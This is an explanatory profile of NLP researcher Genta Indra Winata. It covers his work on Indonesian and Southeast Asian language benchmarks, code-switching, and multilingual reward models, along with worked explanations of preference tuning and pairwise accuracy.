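# Genta Indra Winata on multilingual reward models and low-resource language evaluation

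## Who Genta Winata is and what a reward model does

Genta Indra Winata is an Indonesian researcher at the American bank Capital One. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and most of his research concerns languages that AI developers neglect. From 2020 to 2023 he and his co-authors built tests for Indonesian languages and for text that mixes languages. In 2024 they turned to tests of regional culture and measures of human preference. Since 2025 they have built reward models for many languages. Reward models score or rank the answers of other AI models. Developers use them to train chatbots, so the quality of a chatbot's answers in Javanese or Bengali can depend on how well a reward model distinguishes good answers from bad ones in that language.

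### Career

Winata earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Institut Teknologi Bandung in Indonesia, then a doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology under Pascale Fung, according to *Curriculum*, an undated page on his website. The page gives no years for the degrees, but it lists a 2016 fellowship for first-year doctoral students, which suggests that he started his doctorate around then.

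In his thesis, *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling* (April 2021), Winata studied code-switching, which means mixing two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. People do this mostly in speech, so there are few transcripts for training a speech recogniser. Linguists had proposed rules for where speakers switch, but those rules don't transfer well between language pairs, especially when the two languages are as different as English and Mandarin. Winata instead used data from languages that have more of it. One of his methods used recordings in single languages to train a speech recogniser that adapted quickly to mixed speech. Another generated artificial mixed sentences with a neural network that copied words from two sentences with the same meaning, one in each language.

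After Hong Kong he joined Bloomberg, the financial data company. *Genta Indra Winata*, his speaker profile on the conference-talk site Underline, lists him as a senior research scientist there. He was at Bloomberg by the spring of 2023, when Winata, Aji and colleagues (2023) won an Outstanding Paper award for *NusaX*, a dataset in ten Indonesian local languages. *Faculty win EACL 2023 outstanding paper* (2023), a notice from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, lists Bloomberg among the authors' institutions.

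Winata was at Capital One by May 2025, according to his affiliation in *Behind Maya* (Alam, Kanjula and colleagues, 2025). He may have moved there well before that. In September 2024 he published a survey of preference tuning with Anirban Das, Shi-Xiong Zhang and Sambit Sahu (*Genta Indra Winata*, in the bibliography dblp), and Capital One's *NLP research foundations at ICLR 2026* lists all three as company authors. The same page, written for an April 2026 conference, names Winata as the bank's author on mR3, the more recent of his multilingual reward models.

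### The other Winata

Readers sometimes confuse Genta Winata with Gusti Triandi Winata, who co-wrote M-RewardBench, a test of reward models in 23 languages besides English. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) lists a Gusti Winata of the Cohere For AI Community as an author, and the published version, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), gives the full name. Genta Winata's dblp record, which runs to March 2025 and has some thirty entries for 2024 and 2025, does not include M-RewardBench.

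The mistake is easy to make because Genta Winata has worked with people from the same community. Cohere For AI was the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, and an open network for independent researchers grew around it. The network's best-known project, Aya, involved more than 3,000 of them in 119 countries, according to Cohere For AI's *Aya at a glance*. Maya, the subject of the paper by Alam and colleagues, is an open model that answers questions about images in several languages. Most of its authors belonged to the network, by then renamed the Cohere Labs Community, and they thank it for credit towards machine translation costs. Two of Maya's authors, Shayekh Bin Islam and Drishti Sharma, also worked on M-RewardBench.

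### Low-resource languages, benchmarks and preference pairs

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data (examples with the right answer attached) for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, yet in a comparison by Alam and colleagues, the image model LLaVA-7B scored 67.9 in English and 13.9 in Bengali. Maya, which the team had tuned on instructions in ten languages, including Bengali, scored 50.8 in Bengali. Maya also builds on a different language model, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

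Such scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Every model answers the same items under the same rule, so a difference in scores suggests a difference between the models. Comparing scores across languages takes more care, because if the Bengali items are translated from English, a poor translation can lower the score just as a weak model can. Many languages have no benchmark at all, so a developer may have no measurement that would reveal a model's failures in them.

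A benchmark is simplest when each item has one correct answer, but most requests to a chatbot can have many acceptable answers, some better than others. For these, researchers use preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Suppose someone asks in Javanese how to make river water safe to drink. The advice in answer A is to keep the water at a rolling boil for at least a minute. Answer B is more polished, but its advice is only to heat the water until it steams. A person who reads Javanese and knows something about germs would label A as the better answer.

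### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people prefer, or that another model rates highly in their place. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The classic procedure then has three steps.

Developers first collect preference pairs. Each record holds a prompt, the answer an annotator chose and the one they rejected. A company that hires few readers of Javanese will have few Javanese pairs, or will have to make them by translating English ones.

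Next they train a reward model on the pairs. In its simplest form this model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The pairs contain no scores, only verdicts, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

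P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side applies the logistic function to the difference between the scores, turning it into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

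Training adjusts the reward model to make the human labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human label. If A is labelled better, scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give a penalty of about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the human label would have a probability of only 27% and the penalty would be about 1.31. Larger penalties produce larger corrections, so over many pairs the scores come to follow the annotators' choices, most reliably for the kinds of prompts and the languages that the pairs cover.

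In the third step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, and no one reads most of the answers. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because training without one tends to produce odd, unhelpful answers that still score well.

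Some reward models return more than a number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's answers, and it can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. Gureja and colleagues count LLM judges as reward models because developers can use their verdicts in training, just as they use numerical scores. One example is mR3, which Anugraha, Hung and colleagues trained on 72 languages and describe in *Multilingual Rubric-Agnostic Reward Reasoning Models*.

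To test a reward model of either type, researchers give it preference pairs with known labels and measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the answer labelled better. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the English benchmark on which M-RewardBench builds, has 2,985 such pairs. When a test covers several languages, overall accuracy can hide poor results in one of them. On a hypothetical test with 900 English pairs and 100 Javanese pairs, a model that gets 90% of the English pairs and 55% of the Javanese pairs right would score 86.5% overall, despite doing little better than guessing in Javanese.

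### How errors pass from the judge to the model

The river-water example gives an idea of how much training with that judge can change a chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot can give only answers A and B, each with a starting probability of 50%. If the training reward is the score minus the usual penalty for drift, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

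With β set to 1 and the correct scores, 2 for A and 1 for B, the tuned chatbot gives the safe advice 73% of the time. A reward model might swap those scores if it was trained on little Javanese and had learned from English pairs that polished prose usually wins. The safe advice would then fall to 27%, or to about 12% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5. The chatbot was better before this tuning, but nothing in the training process would reveal that, because the average reward went up.

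Errors of this kind do the most damage when they are systematic. If a reward model overrates some Javanese answers and underrates others without a pattern, many of the mistakes cancel out over thousands of prompts, and the chatbot mainly learns less than it could have. A reward model that consistently favours polished answers, or answers that read like translated English, pushes every update in the same direction. If the developer also uses that reward model to evaluate the finished chatbot, the evaluation has the same bias, and only someone who reads Javanese will notice the problem.

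Most of the research has not measured how often this happens in practice. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, observe that training from human feedback benefits greatly from precise reward models, but that recent work on these models is skewed towards English. Gureja and colleagues found a significant gap between reward models' performance in English and in other languages. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language, the language of the prompt being judged, by 3 to 4% on average on a multilingual version of RewardBench. This counts against the idea that each language needs a reward model trained on its own pairs. Much of what makes an answer good evidently carries over from one language to another. But a model that does better on average can still make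 serious errors on particular prompts, or in languages outside the test.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A reward model can still influence the outcome, because developers often use one to label the pairs.

*RewardBench 2*, a successor to the English benchmark, states that progress in testing reward models has not brought matching gains in the models that developers train with them, and that simpler direct methods are reported to work better in many cases than training against a reward model. High pairwise accuracy in Javanese would be a reason to expect a better Javanese chatbot, but the developer would still have to train the chatbot and test its answers.

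## 2020 to 2023: tests for Indonesian languages and mixed-language text

Indonesia has more than 700 languages, about a tenth of the world's total. In 2020 most of them had no public dataset for testing language models. Winata spent much of the next three years helping to build such datasets. The models he and his co-authors tested on them are now old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

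### Why testing is hard in Indonesia

Aji, Winata and colleagues (2022), in *One Country, 700+ Languages*, described a lack of data even for Indonesian languages with many speakers, such as Javanese (84 million) and Sundanese (34 million). Italian has about as many speakers as Javanese, yet in November 2021 Wikipedia held more than 3 GB of articles in Italian and less than 50 MB in Javanese. Labelled data was even scarcer, and many researchers who had created some never released it.

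Even a team with money for annotators has to decide which variety of Javanese to test. The word for "not" is *ora* in the centre of Java, *gak* in the east and *mboten* in Krama, the polite style used with elders. Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to translate 29 simple sentences into three regional dialects of everyday Javanese and into Krama, then ran three language identification programs on the translations. Google's CLD3 recognised 26 of the 29 Krama sentences as Javanese, 24 of the central ones and only 16 of the eastern ones. The sample is tiny, but the other two programs also did better on Krama and central Javanese than on the eastern dialect. Aji and colleagues attribute this to the programs' training on Javanese Wikipedia, whose contributors write in the central dialect or in Krama. Developers use such programs to collect training text from the web, so a dialect that the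 programs miss will also be rare in that text.

Spelling causes a similar problem because many local languages have no standard spelling in common use. An eastern Javanese speaker may write "there is" as *ana*, *ono* or *onok* but pronounce all three the same way. Speakers also switch languages, sometimes within a single word. On social media, *ngetag* joins a prefix from Betawi, the local language of Jakarta, to the English "tag", and *quotenya* ("his or her quote") adds an Indonesian suffix to an English noun. A test of tidy sentences in one dialect would miss much of this variation.

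### IndoNLU: twelve tasks in the national language

The first of these benchmarks covered only Indonesian, the national language. In *IndoNLU*, Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) brought together twelve existing datasets of tweets, reviews, news and Wikipedia text. They fixed which items were for training and which for testing, because many earlier studies had published neither their code nor their test items, so no one could reproduce their results.

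Five of the tasks are classification, such as naming the emotion in a tweet or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the other seven, a model labels words within a text, such as people's names or the answer to a question about a news story. The makers of the original datasets supplied the labels. For example, several Indonesian linguists had marked online comments as positive, negative or neutral. None of the tasks involves judging which of two answers is better. Preference pairs for Indonesian came only later, with IndoPref.

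The team also collected 23 GB of Indonesian text and used it to train its own model, IndoBERT. They compared IndoBERT with multilingual models using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed items. On classification, the large IndoBERT averaged 88.4 and XLM-R Large, a model trained on 100 languages, averaged 88.3. On the labelling tasks, XLM-R led 81.9 to 81.3.

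On classification, IndoBERT was level with XLM-R Large and well ahead of the older multilingual BERT, which averaged 78.5. Wilie and colleagues' conclusion that Indonesian-only models beat multilingual ones by a large margin therefore holds only against the older model. The better argument for IndoBERT is its size, since it has about 40% fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) than XLM-R Large. Smaller models matter in Indonesia, where Aji and colleagues estimated that the top university's whole computer science faculty had fewer than ten of the graphics processors that AI research needs.

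### NusaX: the same sentences in ten local languages

For NusaX, Winata and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from IndoNLU's sentiment task, mostly comments and reviews from sites such as Twitter and TripAdvisor. They hired 28 translators to translate the sentences into ten local languages, and also had an English version made. Crowdworking platforms didn't support these languages, so the team recruited through Indonesian forums and personal contacts. They ran the project over WhatsApp, and one translator worked on paper and sent in photographs.

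Each language had at least two translators, who checked each other's work. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the team deleted a run of words from 5% of the sentences and expected them to notice and fix the gaps. The team could judge the translations themselves in only a few of the languages. For the rest, they relied on the translators' own reports of their fluency.

Because the sentences are parallel, each one has the same meaning and the same sentiment label in every language. Every language also has the same split of 500 sentences for training, 100 for tuning and 400 for testing. If researchers had collected Balinese and Buginese reviews separately, a low score in Buginese might only mean that the Buginese reviews were harder to classify.

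The table shows one sentence, roughly "Hundreds of houses in Medan are flooded", in all ten languages, along with two models' F1 scores on the whole sentiment test. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that here uses only which words occur, and it was trained only on the sentences in the training set. XLM-R Large had already been trained on a huge amount of other text.

| Language | Sentence | Logistic regression | XLM-R Large |
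|---|---|---|---|
| Acehnese | Meureutoh rumoh di Medan keunong ie raya | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| Balinese | Satusan umah ring medan merendem banjir | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Banjarese | Ratusan rumah di medan tarandam banjir | 75.0 | 86.3 |
| Buginese | Maddatu bola okko medan nala lempe | 77.2 | 70.0 |
| Javanese | Atusan omah ing medan kebanjiran | 73.7 | 84.2 |
| Madurese | Ratosan bangko e medan tarendem banjir | 74.7 | 74.9 |
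| Minangkabau | Ratuihan rumah di medan tarandam banjir | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Ngaju | Ratusan huma hong medan lelep awi banjir | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Sundanese | Ratusan bumi di medan karendem banjir | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| Toba Batak | Marratus jabu di medan na hona banji | 76.3 | 65.5 |

Logistic regression scored between 73 and 78 in every language, which suggests the test was about equally hard in all of them. XLM-R scored 91.6 in Indonesian but between 65.5 and 86.3 in the local languages, so most of that spread probably reflects how well its training had prepared it for each one. It did well in Javanese and Sundanese, which were in its training data, and in Banjarese and Minangkabau, which resemble Indonesian. It scored lower than logistic regression in Buginese and Toba Batak, which share few words with Indonesian.

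Training on related languages could make up for some of the missing data. XLM-R averaged 80.0 when the team trained it on every NusaX language except the one under test, the same as when they trained it on the test language itself. Buginese was the clearest exception, with its score falling from 70.0 to 63.7. Winata and colleagues concluded that a new dataset for a language close to a well-resourced one may not need to be large. The setting was favourable, though, because the training and test sentences came from the same kinds of reviews and comments.

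### What NusaX loses in translation

Translating from Indonesian kept the subjects and names local, which translating from English would not have done. But the sentences still reflect what people chose to write in Indonesian, and a Buginese speaker writing in Buginese might have raised other subjects or made the same complaint differently.

Before translation, the team narrowed the test further by screening out sentences that were politically charged, too closely tied to Bandung and Sundanese life, or difficult to translate into the local languages. This made the work feasible, but sentences that are hard to translate are often the ones where two languages differ most.

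The translations also lost some informality. Indonesians may write *kangen* ("miss") as *kangeeeen* for emphasis, but the team found that stretching the Minangkabau word in the same way could sound unnatural, so it stopped asking translators to preserve such spellings. Checkers also removed some of the language mixing. In a sample of 100 Sundanese translations they had corrected, they had replaced Indonesian words with Sundanese ones in 55. Yet the team notes that Sundanese speakers regularly mix in Indonesian. A model could therefore do well on the Sundanese part of NusaX and still struggle with the way Sundanese speakers text each other.

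The authors acknowledge that the sentences may show traces of translation, and that the dialect depends on the translator. The Madurese, for example, is the dialect spoken in Situbondo, a town in East Java.

### NusaCrowd: pooling the data that existed

Many Indonesian datasets already existed, but most researchers could not find all of them. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, including Winata as a main author, catalogued 137 of them in *NusaCrowd* (2022) and wrote standard loading scripts for 118. They also persuaded the owners of 14 private datasets to make them public. The collection covers Indonesian and 18 regional languages in text, speech and images, though about three quarters of the datasets are Indonesian text. Many of the same people extended the idea to the rest of Southeast Asia in 2024 with SEACrowd.

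Contributors described each dataset in an online form, a specialist reviewed the description, and two maintainers approved the loading script. The team reports that people had originally written, labelled or checked about 90% of the datasets, but it did not relabel all the data. It checked languages partly with the same kind of identification software that had performed poorly on Javanese dialects.

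With the data in one place, the researchers could test models on tasks the models had not been specifically trained to do. They had BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, translate between Indonesian and local languages and scored it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. BLOOMZ averaged between 1.7 and 3.0, depending on the translation direction and the language of the instructions. On NusaX, leaving the original sentences untranslated had scored 8.1 on average. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but BLOOMZ was plainly of no use for translating these languages.

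The speech results were more encouraging, and they matter because people speak many of these languages but seldom write them. A speech recogniser trained only on Minangkabau recordings had a word error rate of 100%. Training the same model on eight Indonesian languages together cut the rate to 17%. In Javanese, the rate fell from 86% to 19%.

NusaCrowd also compared instructions in English and Indonesian, a choice that comes up again with multilingual reward models. On the classification tasks, BLOOMZ and XGLM, another multilingual model, both did better with English instructions, although the text to be classified was in Indonesian or a local language. On translation and summarisation, XGLM did better with Indonesian instructions.

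### English examples for other languages

In *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners*, Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model trained mainly on English could classify text in another language after seeing a few English examples in its prompt. If it could, developers would need far fewer labelled examples in each new language.

The task was to work out what a user wanted from a digital assistant, for instance to see their alarms. For each possible intent, the researchers wrote a separate prompt. It listed some English commands that had this intent, each followed by the word "true", and some that didn't, each followed by "false". The prompt ended with the new command, in German, say, and the model had to predict the next word. The researchers turned its prediction into a confidence score:

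confidence = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

If the model gave "true" a probability of 0.03 and "false" 0.01, its confidence in that intent would be 0.75. The intent with the highest confidence became the answer. This process required no further training of the model.

The best model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. With English examples it classified 79% of German commands correctly, 82% of Spanish ones and 78% of French ones, where guessing would have given about 15%. Examples in the same language as the command raised these figures to 81%, 84% and 85%. English examples alone therefore gave most of the improvement over guessing, though accuracy in French was seven points lower with them. Accuracy depended heavily on model size, and the smallest GPT-2 model got only 24% to 27% with English examples. On a second Spanish dataset GPT-J reached 83%, while the best trained system in the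 comparison reached 88%.

All three languages are European and fairly close to English. Winata, Madotto and colleagues expected the method to work for languages similar to English, and they did not test it on an Indonesian language. The Buginese results in NusaX came from a different kind of model, but they give some reason to doubt that such transfer works equally well for all languages.

### Mixed-language text

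Winata continued to study code-switching, the subject of his thesis, as a separate line of work. His dblp record lists a 2023 survey of research on it, written with Alham Fikri Aji, Zheng Xin Yong and Thamar Solorio, and a 2024 paper on using linguistic theory to help language models generate mixed text. The main experiment, in *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a model that handles two languages separately can also handle them in one sentence. Winata was one of the paper's five equal authors.

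They tested models on four tasks: judging sentiment, translating, summarising conversations and identifying the language of each word. The texts mixed English with Spanish, Tamil, Malayalam or Hindi, or mixed standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic. None included an Indonesian language. They fine-tuned one group of models, each with at most 1.2 billion parameters, by training them further on labelled examples of the task. They only prompted the others, which were the open models BLOOMZ, mT0 and XGLM, with up to 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

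Hinglish is a mix of Hindi and English. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Task and measure | Best fine-tuned model | Best open model with a prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Spanish–English (F1) | 88.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Sentiment, Malayalam–English (F1) | 79.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 |
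| Hinglish to English (BLEU) | 31.9 | 19.3 | 27.6 |
| English to Hinglish (BLEU) | 13.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Summaries of Hinglish chats (ROUGE-L) | 40.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 |
| Language of each word, Hindi–English (F1) | 86.7 | 19.6 | 80.2 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the small fine-tuned models scored highest on every task. GPT-3.5 was 15 points behind them on summaries and more than 12 points behind on both sentiment tests in the table. These scores don't support the paper's description of GPT-3.5 as comparable to the fine-tuned models on everything except translation into Hinglish.

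The gap is good evidence about which method a developer should have chosen in 2023, but weaker evidence that the prompted models didn't understand mixed text. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompted ones were given at most five. Some failures also had little to do with language. To identify the language of each word, a model had to write every word and its label in brackets, and the open models often didn't follow this format or skipped words.

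The models consistently wrote better summaries from English text than from a parallel Hinglish version. When the researchers asked mT0 to translate an English sentence into Hinglish, it repeated the English almost word for word, even when given five examples. A year later, *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) reported that open models still could not handle code-switched text.

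### How current models do

Recent models write some of these languages well, but quality varies a lot between models. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 write texts in Indonesian, three of the NusaX languages (Javanese, Minangkabau and Acehnese) and two other languages. Two native speakers of each language rated the texts' fluency from 1 to 5.

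For sentences of about 15 words written from only a topic, the three models averaged 4.95 in Indonesian, 4.2 in Javanese, 3.6 in Minangkabau and 2.9 in Acehnese. In Minangkabau, Gemini scored 4.9, GPT about 3.7 and Claude 2.1. In Acehnese, Gemini scored 4.7, GPT 2.8 and Claude 1.1. Claude's Acehnese score was close to the lowest possible rating, which raters gave to unintelligible text and text in the wrong language.

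These are the cheaper models in each company's range, and the paper leaves open whether larger ones would do better. The ratings also can't be compared with the NusaX scores, because writing a fluent sentence is a different task from judging sentiment. Still, a low-cost model can now write Acehnese that native speakers find close to natural, whereas XLM-R did worse than simple word statistics at judging sentiment in that language.

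Sinanta and colleagues also tried giving the models three example texts and 300 dictionary words to choose from. This raised the average in Acehnese from 2.9 to 3.9 but lowered it in Javanese from 4.2 to 3.7. An annotator's feedback suggested that dialect differences were again the cause. The Javanese dictionary mainly represents the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, in the centre of Java, while the annotator spoke Arekan, an eastern dialect. Researchers also still study speech levels, and Winata co-wrote a 2025 paper on whether language models understand Javanese honorifics.

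The researchers also had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the same texts. On average, its scores were almost the same as the native speakers' in Indonesian, but 0.4 points too high in Javanese and 0.6 points too high in both Minangkabau and Acehnese. A developer who relied on this judge alone would overestimate how well the models write Minangkabau and Acehnese.

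## 2024: tests of regional culture and measures of human preference

In 2024 Winata helped build larger tests, first covering the rest of Southeast Asia and then food from around the world. He also began to study how developers measure what people prefer. The two lines of work are connected because a model cannot reliably pick the answer a Javanese speaker would prefer if it handles Javanese badly or lacks the local knowledge behind the question.

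### SEACrowd: one catalogue for Southeast Asia

*SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra et al., 2024) extended NusaCrowd's approach to Southeast Asia, which has about 1,300 indigenous languages and 671 million people. Most contributors were researchers and engineers based in the region, and Winata was a major contributor. Using a similar system of forms and loading scripts, the contributors catalogued 498 datasets and wrote scripts for 399.

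The catalogue includes 980 of the region's languages, but more than 700 of them have only one or two datasets, typically word lists or unlabelled text. Only 22 of the languages have sentiment analysis data. Lovenia and colleagues also traced the origins of 259 of their test sets. About 70% lacked cultural relevance, many because their makers had machine-translated them from English. Only about 10% came from projects meant to capture local culture.

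SEACrowd's own tests reuse existing datasets, so their questions vary. One may ask whether a review is positive, and another may come from a school exam. Aya-101, an open model for 101 languages, did best on the text-understanding tasks, which cover 33 of the region's languages. GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-R came next, with median F1 scores of about 60 out of 100.

To test whether models write these languages naturally, the researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish original text from translated text and ran it on chatbot answers in nine languages. It labelled 59% of the sentences from SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore for the region, as natural, but only 17% of GPT-4's. Aya-101, the model that understood the languages best, had the lowest share, at 8%.

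These percentages may be unreliable. The classifier labelled only 79% of its test sentences correctly, and it labelled just 9% of the models' English sentences as natural, although most of these models are strongest in English. It may have been detecting chatbot style as well as traces of translation.

### CVQA: questions about local photographs

Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) based *CVQA*, a test of cultural knowledge, on photographs of local life. Alham Fikri Aji and several of Winata's other regular collaborators are co-authors, but Winata is not. The core team at MBZUAI recruited fluent speakers through language groups and research networks, and offered co-authorship to anyone who supplied at least 100 validated questions.

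Contributors chose pictures, preferably their own, and wrote up to three questions about each in the local language. Each question has one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The contributors also translated the questions and answers into English, and a second person from the same country and language group checked each item. The benchmark has 10,374 questions from 30 countries in 31 languages, including Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau. A typical question asks which city a pictured monument is in and gives Jakarta, Bandung, Bali and Surabaya as the options.

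Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.4% on the English questions and 74.3% on the local-language ones, while the best open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell from 49.6% to 35.5%. The pictures and questions were the same in both cases, so LLaVA's 14-point drop came from the language. GPT-4o dropped only about one point, so most of its errors probably came from not recognising what was in the picture or not knowing enough about it.

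Multiple choice also made the test easier. When Romero and colleagues removed the options from the English prompt, LLaVA's score dropped to about 30%. They warn against ranking countries by score, because contributors in some places wrote simple "what is this?" questions while those in others wrote questions that need deeper knowledge.

### WorldCuisines: naming a dish despite a false clue

*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on food, one of the categories in which the models had done worst on CVQA. Winata led this open-source project with collaborators from universities, companies and research communities in several countries. They worked on it outside their jobs. Annotators picked dishes tied to a particular culture from Wikipedia's lists and recorded each one's ingredient category, cuisine and places of origin. The resulting collection has 2,414 dishes from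 189 countries, with 6,045 images.

Native speakers then translated a set of question templates into 30 varieties of 23 languages. Seven of the languages have two varieties, such as a formal and a casual style. In one question, a model is given a picture of coxinha, a Brazilian snack, and has to answer "What is the common name for this dish in Brazil?" In the multiple-choice version, it picks from five names. The wrong ones belong to similar dishes, which the team found by comparing their written descriptions.

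The benchmark has more than a million questions, but far fewer distinct problems. Each part of the larger test set has 15,000 questions, which come from asking about roughly 500 pictures in 30 language varieties. The team left out any dish without its own Wikipedia page, so the food of communities that Wikipedia covers poorly is probably missing.

The most original part is a test with misleading context. For example, a question might show a picture of eggs benedict and begin, "Yesterday I had a nice lunch at a Korean restaurant." The user then says they are about to eat the dish in the picture and asks what it is called. The lunch is irrelevant, so a model that recognises the dish should ignore it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no context, with a true clue about the place or cuisine, and with a misleading clue.

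| Model and format | No context | True clue | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five options | 88.5 | 91.6 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, five options | 77.1 | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, five options | 77.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini, five options | 72.8 | 81.7 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, no options | 21.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |

GPT-4o scored six points lower, and GPT-4o Mini fifteen points lower, when the prompt included an irrelevant sentence. The three versions may not use exactly the same dishes, so some of the drop could come from harder pictures. Even so, the results suggest that these models relied on the prompt's wording when they had trouble identifying a dish from its picture. The list of names also helped GPT-4o, which usually picked the right name out of five but produced it only about a fifth of the time without the list.

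### Where such tests stand in late 2026

All of those models are now old, and the best current ones have closed much of the language gap. In *DEEPSEA* (October 2026), Han, Mishra and colleagues tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Professional translators supplied the versions that didn't already exist. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems. The better-resourced group is Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino, and the low-resource group includes Javanese, Sundanese, Burmese and Khmer.

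| Model | English | Four better-resourced languages | Eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash does almost as well in Khmer or Sundanese as in Thai. Its score drops more on questions about a passage of text, from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in the low-resource group. The small open models do far worse, and they matter because anyone can run them cheaply. But Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the newest open models perform. Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better when told to work in English than in the language of the question, which is relevant to designing a multilingual judge.

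Four of the five tasks in DEEPSEA were adapted from English text in other benchmarks, and the fifth uses Indonesian questions on biology, chemistry and physics. A high score can therefore show that a model can do mathematics in Javanese without showing that it knows much about Java. Translation is the usual way to build such tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks that is also from October, counted each dataset once for every language it covers. By that count, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was written in the language itself, and 8% was partly adapted.

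The benchmarks based on local culture tended to cover few languages. Low-resource languages typically had tests for only one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the ten best-resourced languages. Tests of safety or toxicity were rare in all languages and almost absent for low-resource ones. For example, a developer can now quite easily test a model's arithmetic in Sundanese, but would struggle to find a test of whether it gives dangerous advice in that language.

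### A survey of preference tuning

In the survey Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, reviewed the methods developers use to train models on human preferences. The authors work at Capital One and Columbia University. They sort the methods mainly by four questions:

- **Where do the training answers come from?** In online methods such as PPO, the model keeps writing new answers during training and receives feedback on them. Offline methods such as the original DPO learn from a fixed set of answers.
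- **What does the model produce or process?** Most methods deal with text, some with images, and very few with speech.
- **Which languages did the researchers study?** The options are English, other languages, or several languages together.
- **How fine is the reward?** Most methods reward a whole answer, while a few reward each token (a word or piece of a word).

The survey's main table lists 54 methods. It marks 47 as English only and four as multilingual. The other three have no language marked, and at least one of them deals with physical movement. These labels reflect what researchers studied rather than the limits of the methods. DPO, for example, is marked English only, but nothing in its mathematics depends on English, and other researchers have since used it in many languages.

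### The argument for tuning beyond English

A single paragraph near the end of the survey, on "multilingual, multicultural, and pluralistic" preference tuning, contains the most direct case in Winata's published work for aligning models beyond English. He and his co-authors write that developers have put substantial resources into making language models safe, but "the safety of multilingual LLMs remains underexplored". They cite a few early attempts: one that tunes for safety and general quality together in many languages, one that uses DPO to reduce toxic text, and one that brings reasoning in other languages closer to reasoning in the dominant one. They then call for research on culture and for wider coverage of regional languages, dialects and code-switching.

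There is good evidence that researchers had neglected the subject. The survey's own table shows this for 2024, and the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues found almost no safety tests for low-resource languages two years later. The survey explains much less about why the neglect does harm. If tuning in English carried over fully to Javanese, Javanese speakers would lose little from the lack of Javanese preference pairs.

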